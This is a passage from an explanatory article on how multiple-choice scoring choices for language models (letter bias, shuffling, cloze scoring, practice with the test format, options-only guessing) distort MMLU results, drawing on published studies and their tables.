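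The evidence is less clear for other models. Without labels, the bias shrank only from 8.5 to 7.0 points for LLaMA-30B, and it grew from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama-2-13B. Removing the labels also changed the scoring for the open models, because Zheng and colleagues then had to compare the probabilities of whole options. Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on their 11 models, but the bias changed so differently across models that they couldn't tell how much of it comes from letters and how much from positions.

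They also replaced A to D with common symbols, such as the dollar sign and the ampersand, and then with rare characters. Accuracy fell for every model with both sets, and most models became more biased. Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth with the rare characters, which may mean that it was overfitted to the test's usual style. Switching to other familiar labels has less effect. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 67.2% with capital letters, 67.0% with small letters and 65.8% with digits.

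Asking a model to avoid bias doesn't help much. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them without bias, its bias rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Having it reason first lowered the figure to 4.5. Worked examples could also reverse the bias. LLaMA-30B was biased against C without examples and towards it with five.

### What happens when testers shuffle MMLU

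Randomly shuffling the options is a less extreme test than moving every correct answer to A, because it keeps the correct answers spread roughly evenly across the letters. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options twice for ten models and counted how often each model was right in both the original and a shuffled version. All ten scored lower on this measure than on ordinary MMLU. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are not robust.

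But a model can't be right on both versions more often than it is right on the first, so its score could hardly have risen under this measure. Guessing alone produces a large drop. Someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% on one version, but is right on both for only 62.5% of the questions, because a blind guess has a one in 16 chance of being right both times. The last column below shows the result of that calculation for each model's original score.

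| Model | Original score (%) | Right in both (%) | Expected from blind guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 39.6 |

For all ten models, the result is within 4 points of what guessing predicts. The remainder could come from letter bias or from partial knowledge, since a model that rates two options about equally likely may pick a different one each time. By the same calculation, guessing explains most of the larger drops that Gupta and colleagues found in problem-solving subjects such as mathematics, where the models had less stored knowledge and so guessed more. Their measure corrects reasonably well for lucky guesses, but it isn't good evidence that shuffling makes models less accurate.

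Shuffling could still do some harm itself. Numerical options usually run from smallest to largest, and Gupta and colleagues found that over 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order. An option such as "all of the above" also stops making sense if it moves up the list. Alzahrani and colleagues edited three subjects by hand to remove such cases before shuffling the options. Scores then rose for four of their 11 models and fell for seven, with changes from −8.3 to +6.0 points. If the new order randomly changed whether 30% of answers were marked correct, a shift of about 3 points would be unremarkable with only 300 questions.

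In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) shuffled the whole test for two OpenAI models and had each model write the number of its chosen option. The scores are F1, which combines two kinds of error and is close to accuracy here.

| Model | Examples | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | Five | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 0.76 | 0.73 |
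| GPT-4o mini | Five | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Guan and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They found clearer losses in tasks with longer inputs, such as choosing between two long answers to a question. On MMLU, only the smaller model's score changed by more than a point, and only without examples. A stable total doesn't prove that the model gave the same answers. Scoring written replies may also have helped keep the scores stable, since written replies were mostly steadier than first-token choices in *Look at the Text*.

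### Correcting for the bias

One way to correct for a model's bias toward certain letters is to show each question with its options in several orders and average the probabilities the model gives to each option's text. If each order moves the options along by one place, four orders put every text beside every letter once. This takes four times as much computation. Zheng and colleagues propose a method called PriDe that needs less. It estimates the model's bias toward each letter from a small sample of questions and removes it from the model's answers to the rest.

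PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a preference for that letter and a belief in the option beside it, rescaled so that the four results add up to 1:

P(letter) = preference(letter) × belief(option) / Z

Z is the rescaling factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over the four orders, each letter appears once with every option, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's total. Any remaining difference between the letters comes from the preference. PriDe therefore averages each letter's log-probability over the four orders and converts the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. It does this for a sample of questions, averages the results, and corrects every other question by division:

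corrected belief(option) ∝ P(letter) / preference(letter)

Suppose the model's estimated preferences are 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D. On a new question, it assigns probabilities of 0.40 to A, 0.15 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.30 to D, so letter scoring picks A. Dividing each probability by the preference for that letter gives 1.0, 0.5, 0.75 and 3.0, which rescale to 0.19, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.57. The corrected answer is D, as A came first only because the model usually gives that letter a high probability.

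With a sample of 5% of the questions, the whole procedure costs 1.15 times an ordinary run and needs no answer key. These are MMLU scores without worked examples, in percent:

| Model | Uncorrected | PriDe, 5% sample | Four orders for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 35.8 | 40.2 | 46.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 54.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 68.0 | 69.8 |

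Across 20 models, PriDe raised accuracy by a mean of 1.2 points, and averaging over the four option orders raised it by 4.9. For Llama-2-7B, both methods cut the bias by about three quarters, yet PriDe recovered less than half of the accuracy. A fixed preference for certain letters is therefore only part of the problem. The order of the options also affects individual questions in ways that one correction for the whole test can't capture, and averaging over the four orders evens out these effects.

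Under the formula with blind guessing, Llama-2-7B's uncorrected score implies that it knew and delivered the answer to 14% of the questions. Averaging over four orders raises the figure to 29%. The model learned nothing between the two measurements, so the ordinary run failed to show at least half of the knowledge the model could use, although averaging may also have turned some partial knowledge into right answers.

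PriDe assumes that the part of a model's prediction that comes from an option's content doesn't change with the option's place in the list. That assumption fails for "all of the above". PriDe can also overcorrect a model with little bias, as it did with Llama-2-70B, whose measured bias rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points. A letter preference estimated on one group of subjects mostly works for correcting answers in another, but accuracy can fall slightly when the subjects are very different.

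A test's designers can avoid some of this by including every order of the options, as *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) does for a set of Japanese questions with three options each. A model that always gives the same letter then scores exactly 33%, which is chance level. This stops a bias towards one letter from raising the score, but the model still loses marks when that bias outweighs an answer it has learned. To recover those marks, the tester has to combine the model's answers to the same question across several orders.

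## Do higher-scoring models know more, or handle multiple choice better?

Higher-scoring models usually know more and handle multiple choice better. Models trained with more computing power score higher on MMLU whatever the question format, which suggests that they know more. But among models trained with similar computing power, most of the lead that models from late 2023 and 2024 held over older ones seems to have come from practice with multiple-choice questions.

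### An early clue

In the paper that introduced MMLU, UnifiedQA scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% with 175 billion. The smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%, higher than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

UnifiedQA's extra training on question-answering datasets is the obvious explanation, but it could have taught the model facts as well as how to answer test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also scored UnifiedQA differently, choosing the option whose words overlapped most with its reply, so the model never had to link its answer to a letter.

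Three other models received similar training, which also included MMLU's own development and validation questions. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, scored 32.4%, well above the scores of the three smaller GPT-3 models. RoBERTa and ALBERT scored only 27.9% and 27.1%, so practice alone doesn't produce a high score.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested the idea on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. A newer model may score higher simply because it was trained with more compute (the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining), so they compared models at equal compute. A standard estimate of compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama-2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens,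 while Llama-3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion, so both used roughly 8 × 10^23 operations.

They then fitted this equation to the MMLU scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is compute, r is chance level, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

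Under the first section's formula, a lead of 7.3 points means that the newer models knew and delivered the answers to about 10% more of the questions. Either more knowledge or better delivery could produce that lead. For a model that knows half the answers, raising b from 0.75 to 0.95 would be enough.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 because developers began reporting new training practices around then. The makers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores. All of these practices can count as training on the test task, which the paper treats as legitimate, unlike training on the test's own questions.

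The exact cutoff month matters little. The lead was 7.4 points with a cutoff in September 2023 and 5.6 with one in January 2024. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points, a larger gap than either cutoff produced. The date is therefore only a rough stand-in for how a developer prepared the training data.

### Giving every model the same practice

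Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so nobody can directly measure how much practice each model had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave all 56 models the same large amount of practice. They fine-tuned each finished model, or trained it further, on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. If the newer models led because they had practiced more, their lead should disappear after this training.

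After fine-tuning, the newer models scored half a point below the older ones, well within the margin of error. The older models had gained far more, some rising more than 10 points from chance.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the newer models' lead using only older models. They copied the older models that had at least as much compute as the smallest newer model, fine-tuned the copies for a single pass through the questions, and compared them with the original older models. The copies led by 8.6 points, slightly more than newer models had led older ones, so practice can produce a lead of about that size. When both groups then received the full training, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

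After all the models were fine-tuned, compute still predicted their scores very well, and the equation explained 98.9% of the variation between them. Models with more compute scored much higher, which equal practice can't explain. This suggests that they had learned more in pretraining.

Fine-tuning considerably changed how different developers' models compared. Before it, every Pythia model scored at chance, and Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 at equal compute. Afterwards, all three families scored nearly the same at equal compute. Across all the models, ranks changed by 4.8 places on average and by 16 at most.

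Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend this procedure as a general remedy. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers didn't ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as normal preparation. But fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 400 hours for running all the tests.

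### The same questions without letters

Another way to remove the advantage of practice is to stop asking multiple-choice questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used cloze scoring, which hides the options, the difference in MMLU scores between newer and older models fell to less than one point.

They made the opposite change to two tests that normally use cloze scoring, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing sensible endings to descriptions). The table shows the difference between newer and older models, in points. Newer models score higher in every row of the letter-scoring column, but none of the differences in the other two columns is statistically significant.

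| Test | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring | Letter scoring after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The lead on MMLU is 6.8 points in this comparison and 7.3 in the main analysis. The ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag results also count against the suspicion that newer models had simply memorised MMLU questions. Memorising those questions would not help with the school science in ARC-Challenge or the everyday scenes in HellaSwag, yet a lead appeared on both tests once the answer options were labelled with letters.

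Gu and colleagues supply a clear example. They scored 15 base models on MMLU both ways, with five worked examples. These are eight of them, in percent:

| Model | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 37.7 | 25.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 42.1 | 28.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| OLMo-7B, April 2024 version | 42.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.1 | 66.6 |
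| Llama-3-70B | 60.7 | 79.8 |

The April 2024 version of OLMo-7B, also called OLMo 1.7, was pretrained partly on instruction data. The Allen Institute for AI announced a 24-point improvement on MMLU over the previous version, but with cloze scoring the improvement was only 1.9 points. Most of the announced gain therefore probably came from better use of the multiple-choice format rather than greater knowledge.

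The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. Llama-2-7B beats the newer OLMo by 2.0 points with cloze scoring but trails it by 8.2 points with letter scoring.

### Could the newer models still know more?

Cloze scores lie in a narrower range than letter scores, so they would understate a real difference in knowledge. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-70B, the letter score rises by 33.6 points and the cloze score by only 16.3. At that ratio, if the newer models' 6.8-point lead had come entirely from knowledge, a lead of about 3.3 points should have remained with cloze scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a difference of 0.8. The conversion is rough, but the narrower range seems to explain only part of the drop.

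Fine-tuning might also have taught the older models some of the missing facts, since the practice questions came from real tests and may cover some of the same material as MMLU. But the questions contained only about 30 million tokens, and even three passes over them amount to about 1/22,000 of Llama-2's pretraining text. That seems too little to teach a model law, virology and 55 other subjects. Testing the fine-tuned models with cloze scoring would check this more directly, because new facts should raise those scores and practice with answer letters should not.

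A follow-up paper, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), offers indirect evidence that facts from a training set aren't needed. It replaces the fine-tuning set with a single example from the test and reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. On the mathematics tests GSM8K and MathQA, this made the rankings of models agree much better, as ordinary fine-tuning does. But the result may not carry over to MMLU, most of which depends more on stored facts than mathematics does.

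Fine-tuning may also have closed the gap partly by hurting the newer models' performance. At the usual settings, it lowered the scores of several models, most of them recent, including Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen 2. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used gentler settings for those models. They also tried searching for the best setting for each newer model but not for the older ones. The newer models then led by half a point, which was still too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

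In a separate analysis, the paper estimates the part of the newer models' lead that did not come from practice at −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9. That is compatible with a real lead of about 1.4 points, but not with one of 7.

Training on the test task also includes more than practice with the format. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, so developers can train on the closest matches. Even the top-ranked documents resembled the questions only moderately. Training on them may therefore teach a model more about a test's subjects than its layout, and a higher score would then partly reflect greater knowledge. If that knowledge had been the main advantage of the newer models in the 2025 study, they should have kept more of their advantage under cloze scoring.

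Practice explains less of the lead on MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, where fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. The practice questions mostly had four options, while most MMLU-Pro questions have ten, so the models had little practice with letters such as G and H. When the researchers cut every question to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points. The practice therefore seems fairly specific to the format, though this doesn't rule out a small advantage in knowledge.

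The pattern appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models as well as in base models. Among those 36, the newer models led by 6.3 points on MMLU before fine-tuning, and the difference was 0.1 points afterwards. All the models in the study date from mid-2024 or earlier.

### Is cloze scoring a purer measure of knowledge?

Strong models score far lower with cloze scoring, which hides the answer options and requires no letters, than with multiple choice. Hiding the options doesn't change a model's stored knowledge, so cloze scores don't measure knowledge alone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prefer cloze scoring for predicting how small models will improve with scale, partly because multiple-choice tests are meant to measure knowledge rather than skill at multiple choice.

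*Models Know Models Best* compares the two methods without worked examples on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Their average MMLU score was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze scoring. Letters also did better on science questions, but cloze scoring did better on tests in which a model continues a passage. On HellaSwag, the models averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Worked examples narrowed the gaps, but even ten didn't close all of them.

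The wording of the questions explains much of this. In HellaSwag, the model predicts what happens next in a description, which is close to what it does in pretraining. Many MMLU questions take the form "Which of the following...", which makes little sense when the options are hidden. Suppose the question is which option is a renewable energy source, and the hidden options are coal, oil, solar and natural gas. A model with good knowledge of the subject might predict "wind". A question like "Which of the following statements is true?" gives the model almost no information about the answer.

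Letter scoring lets the model compare the options, which can raise its score with little knowledge of the subject. For example, it may rule out three absurd options, or choose one because it is much more precise than the others. Part of the 23.5-point difference could therefore come from knowledge that cloze scoring does not measure, and part could come from skill at elimination.

The paper also proposes using a small classifier to choose the method for each question, trained on which method worked better for other models. This raised scores substantially, while choosing by hand-written rules about the wording often lowered them. But the classifier's input includes the index of the answer. If that means the correct answer, the classifier could learn, for example, to choose the letter method whenever the correct letter is one that models tend to favour, so some of the improvement might not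 reflect knowledge.

Despite these problems, the two methods agree on most large differences between models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found a correlation of 0.92 between letter and cloze scores on MMLU across 70 models, so about 85% of the variation in one score is predictable from the other. Both methods are therefore likely to show a large gap between two models, such as the one between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B. The remaining 15% allows for cases like the two OLMo models.

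### Why a known answer can look improbable

Cloze scoring, among other format problems, tends to give longer options lower probabilities. Testers offset this with length normalisation, which divides an option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens or characters. Gu and colleagues found that on MMLU, dividing by tokens raised the average cloze score of their 15 models from 39.5% to 41.9%, and dividing by characters raised it to 42.2%.

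A model can also understand a question but choose the wrong option because the right one is worded unusually. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. A model that understands the question will give high probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. Since probabilities have to add up to 1, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and the common word "puddle" can come out ahead. They call this surface form competition because different wordings of one idea compete for probability.

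Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it has without the question:

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral text)

For this test the neutral text is "? the answer is:". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "puddle" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00002 after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.0002 and 0.000001. The uncorrected method picks "puddle" because it is the more probable answer after the question. But the question made "puddle" only 50 times more probable and "whirlpool bath" 200 times more probable, so the corrected method picks "whirlpool bath".

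Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by length may work for a similar reason. Longer texts are usually less probable whatever the question is, so length is a crude estimate of the probability in the denominator.

The correction can greatly change how much a model appears to know. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 17.2% with raw probabilities, 27.2% with length normalisation and 42.8% with the correction. A tester could have concluded that the model knew nothing or a fair amount, depending on the scoring method. But the correction isn't always better. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 model scored 77.2% with length normalisation and 53.5% with the correction.

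It is less certain that competing wordings cause the low scores. Holtzman and colleagues checked this on COPA, a test in which a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. They turned each question around so that the model rated the same sentence after each option, instead of rating the options, which left no wordings to compete. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, this raised the average raw score by only 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 points from the correction. If competition had been the main problem, the two gains should have been about the same. The largest GPT-3 model's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reworked sentences were less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

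*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) identifies cases where competition can't have changed the model's choice. Suppose the best option has a probability of 0.50, the runner-up has 0.10, and texts that aren't options have 0.35 in total. Even if the runner-up gained all of that 0.35, it would reach only 0.45, and the best option would still win. When the options are hidden, though, their probabilities will often be too small for this guarantee to apply.

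In Gu and colleagues' tests, correcting for common wording gave an average cloze score of 42.2% on MMLU, the same as dividing by characters. On OpenBookQA, the correction scored 11.6 points higher than dividing by characters. So competing wordings are probably not the main reason strong models do so much worse on MMLU with cloze scoring. A likelier cause is that cloze prompts leave out the answer options, which no adjustment to the probabilities can replace. Holtzman and colleagues make the same point about "all of the above".

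### Taking the better score

Letter scoring understates what weak models know and cloze scoring understates what strong models know, so the OLMES standard from Gu and colleagues requires testers to run both and report the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo model, follows this rule for its multiple-choice tests.

The rule makes sense if the aim is to find the most that each model can do, because a poor format can hide knowledge but can't create it (see the second section). The rule also makes one set of results usable for both small and large models. Under letter scoring alone, Pythia-6.7B and Falcon-7B would score close to chance, although their cloze scores are 37.7% and 42.1%.

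But the two scores aren't on the same scale, so the rule can mislead when it picks different formats for different models. Falcon-7B and the April 2024 OLMo have almost the same cloze score, but the rule reports the cloze score for Falcon and the letter score for OLMo, a gap of 12.3 points. Some of that gap could be knowledge that OLMo can show only when the prompt includes the options, but Falcon might show similar knowledge if it had learned to use letters. Reporting both scores for both models would be more informative for comparing their knowledge.

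### Why scores rise suddenly

MMLU scores tend to stay at chance as models grow and then rise quickly, as they did between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. Researchers use the word "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly at some scale. It would be strange for knowledge of 57 subjects to emerge that way, since a model should learn facts a few at a time.

Practice with the format changes the point at which scores begin to rise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of practice questions and estimated that point each time. The last column shows the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute, where 1 is a perfect fit.

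| Practice questions | Operations at which scores leave chance | Fit of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |

A model needed about as much compute as Pythia-6.9B to beat chance without practice, but one on the scale of Pythia-410M could do so after practicing on 64,000 questions. As the amount of practice increased, the sudden rise in scores with compute gradually became steady. This suggests that the smaller models had already been learning facts but couldn't show them in their answers.

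The same thing happens during the training of a single model. Gu and colleagues tracked the April 2024 OLMo and found that its cloze score rose early, while its letter score stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens. The letter score then overtook the cloze score. This is consistent with an earlier OLMo model, which learned symbol binding over a short stretch of its training.

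Madaan and colleagues saw the jump at about 800 billion tokens in a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch. They also trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values. The ten models averaged 25.9% with letters and 37.5% with cloze scoring. The cloze scores also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 for letters.

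On a scale where 1 means the score rose at every checkpoint and 0 means no trend, the cloze scores reached 0.95 during training and the letter scores 0.09. Developers who used letter scores at this stage to choose between two collections of training text would be choosing almost at random. Madaan and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for such decisions.

A common explanation of emergence is that accuracy gives no credit for a near miss, so a model could improve steadily without any change in its score until the right letter becomes the most probable. The Brier score avoids this by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it on MMLU with lettered answers, and the sharp rise remained. With cloze scoring, the rise disappeared even when they measured plain accuracy. The jump on MMLU therefore comes mainly from the format, not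 from scoring answers as either right or wrong.

### Luck in training

Whether a small model learns the format at all may depend partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took the finished model and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions, repeating the process with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

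When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%. With more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or above. At 10% they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or higher, although they were all trained on the same kinds of data in the same proportions. All copies of a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored around chance or better at 10%.

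Lack of knowledge alone can't explain those models' near-zero scores, because guessing would have scored far higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute the scores to the models' failure to answer in the multiple-choice format. Their scoring must have required a valid answer, because a method that compares only the four letters would have given such models about 25%. The models still fell into two groups when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

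On this account, a sudden jump in a plot of scores against model size can be partly due to chance. If each point comes from a single training run, one model may have failed to learn the answer format while the next succeeded, even if the probability of success rises gradually with size. Two small models with the same knowledge could then differ by 25 points or more because only one of them learned the format.

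It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary pretraining. The Qwen models had already learned the format once, and the experiment tested how they relearned it after damage. None of them fully recovered the original model's score. Madaan and colleagues' ten models started from scratch, but their training stopped while their letter scores were all still close to chance. Finding out how much the timing of the jump varies would require continuing such runs for several hundred billion more tokens.

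## What happens when the question or the answer choices are taken away?

Models released in 2024 and 2025 can pick the right option on about 39 to 49% of MMLU questions without seeing the question. When researchers instead hide the options and have a model write its own answer, it may get only about half as many questions right as it does on a multiple-choice test. The options therefore help a model both by containing clues and by letting it choose an answer rather than produce one.

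### Choosing an answer without the question

One question in ARC, a test of school science, asks what scientists find at sites where large meteoroids may have hit the ground. The options are "carbon deposits", "volcanic materials", "strike-slip faults" and "bowl-shaped craters". *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) reports a test in which Llama-2-70B was given only the options and had to guess the question. The model wrote a question about the results of an asteroid impact, then correctly chose the craters.

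Balepur and colleagues gave four open models the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions, using worked examples that also left out the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common correct letter. They then tested three possible explanations.

To check whether the models had memorised the test, the researchers showed them each question but made the options useless, by leaving them out, leaving them blank or putting the correct answer beside all four letters. A model that remembered the correct letter for a question could still have answered it. The scores beat the simple rule only once, by a small margin. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the letters, but a model that remembered the text of an answer, such as "bowl-shaped craters", and not its letter, D, would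 also have failed.

The models did worse on MMLU when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together, so they must gain something from comparing the options. Some options might still look right or wrong by themselves.

Finally, the models might infer the missing question from the options. Having them guess a question and then answer it gave about the same accuracy on MMLU as showing only the options. But the two methods often succeeded on different questions, with agreement between 0.15 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guessing the question can also mislead a model. Given the options aluminium, copper, plastic and water, Llama-2-70B generated a question about which material conducts electricity best and chose copper. The real question was which material was least likely to let electricity flow.

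Newer models can do this too. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 MMLU questions, with and without written reasoning. These are the options-only scores of six of them, in percent:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5 | 45.3 |
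| GPT-5 mini | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 38.8 | 40.4 |

The researchers prompted the models to use any strategy necessary. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, most scores fell by a few points, but all stayed well above chance. Across three tests, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 cases when the models saw only the options, compared with 25 of 36 when they also saw the question.

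The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they choose. They recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements, looked for patterns and guessed the question. On MMLU, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning in 77% of the cases where the models chose correctly and 13% of those where they didn't. The models also relied on shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence, though it passed their checks. For example, when the researchers duplicated an option, the models either mentioned the duplicate or changed their answer.

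Some of these strategies use knowledge of the subject, such as rejecting an option because spiders don't eat grass, while others don't, such as picking the messiest number. An options-only score counts correct answers from both, so it doesn't measure how much of a test a model could pass by tricks alone.

### Do models take the full test in the same way?

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Models score much higher on MMLU with the question than without it, so they can't be relying on the options alone. Balepur and colleagues also looked at the models' reasoning when they had both the question and the options. The models used shallow cues there too, but usually to check an answer they had already worked out.

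A more direct test would keep the options and change the question. If the question about electricity asked for the best conductor instead of the worst, a model that uses the question should switch its answer from plastic to copper, while one that uses only the options would give the same answer both times.

Balepur and colleagues describe a case where changing an option showed that a model had used a shortcut. An ARC question asks which item best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but only because the other items belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

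If clues in the options help a model guess, a given score implies less knowledge. The first section's formula sets the guessing rate g at 0.25, so a score of 88% means that the model knew and delivered 84% of the answers. If g were 0.45, close to the options-only scores above, that figure would be 78%. For a score of 60%, the figure would drop from 47% to 27%. The true guessing rate is probably between 0.25 and 0.45, because a model's options-only score includes questions on subjects it knows well, where it can easily reject wrong options. Its guesses on questions it can't answer are likely to be worse.

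In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on questions left out of that training. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. After allowing for guessing, it could answer 19% of MMLU questions and 34% of MMLU-Pro questions from clues in the options.

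MMLU-Pro is less sensitive to the prompt than MMLU, but its correct answers seem easier to pick out from the options alone. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of its extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written text is easier to tell apart from the original answers. They found the same pattern in an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, on which the trained model scored 61%. A change that makes a test harder for models that read the questions can therefore also make it easier to answer from the options alone.

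### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, kept the question but removed its answer. In 13,346 MMLU questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. In the earlier question about insulin, this phrase would take the place of "the pancreas", and the model would have to reject the stomach, the liver and the kidney. They tested 16 models without worked examples. These are some of the scores in English, in percent:

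| Model | Original | Changed | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 12 | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 24 | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 29 | 11 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 26 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 46 | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78 | 30 | 48 | 62% |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 73 | 16 | 57 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 | 9 | 57 | 86% |

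On average, the models lost 57% of their original score. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take a large drop as a sign that a model answers from memory and a small one as a sign that it reasons. But a small drop is impressive only if the original score was high, because a model that guessed every answer would lose nothing. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, has one of the smallest drops because it was already close to chance.

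Lack of knowledge can't explain the lowest scores. If GPT-3.5 had guessed evenly among the options, it would have scored about 25%, not 9%, so it must have avoided the new option. As the paper points out, "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom correct, so a model may have learned not to choose it. To measure this habit, a tester could replace a wrong option with the phrase and see how often the model picks it.

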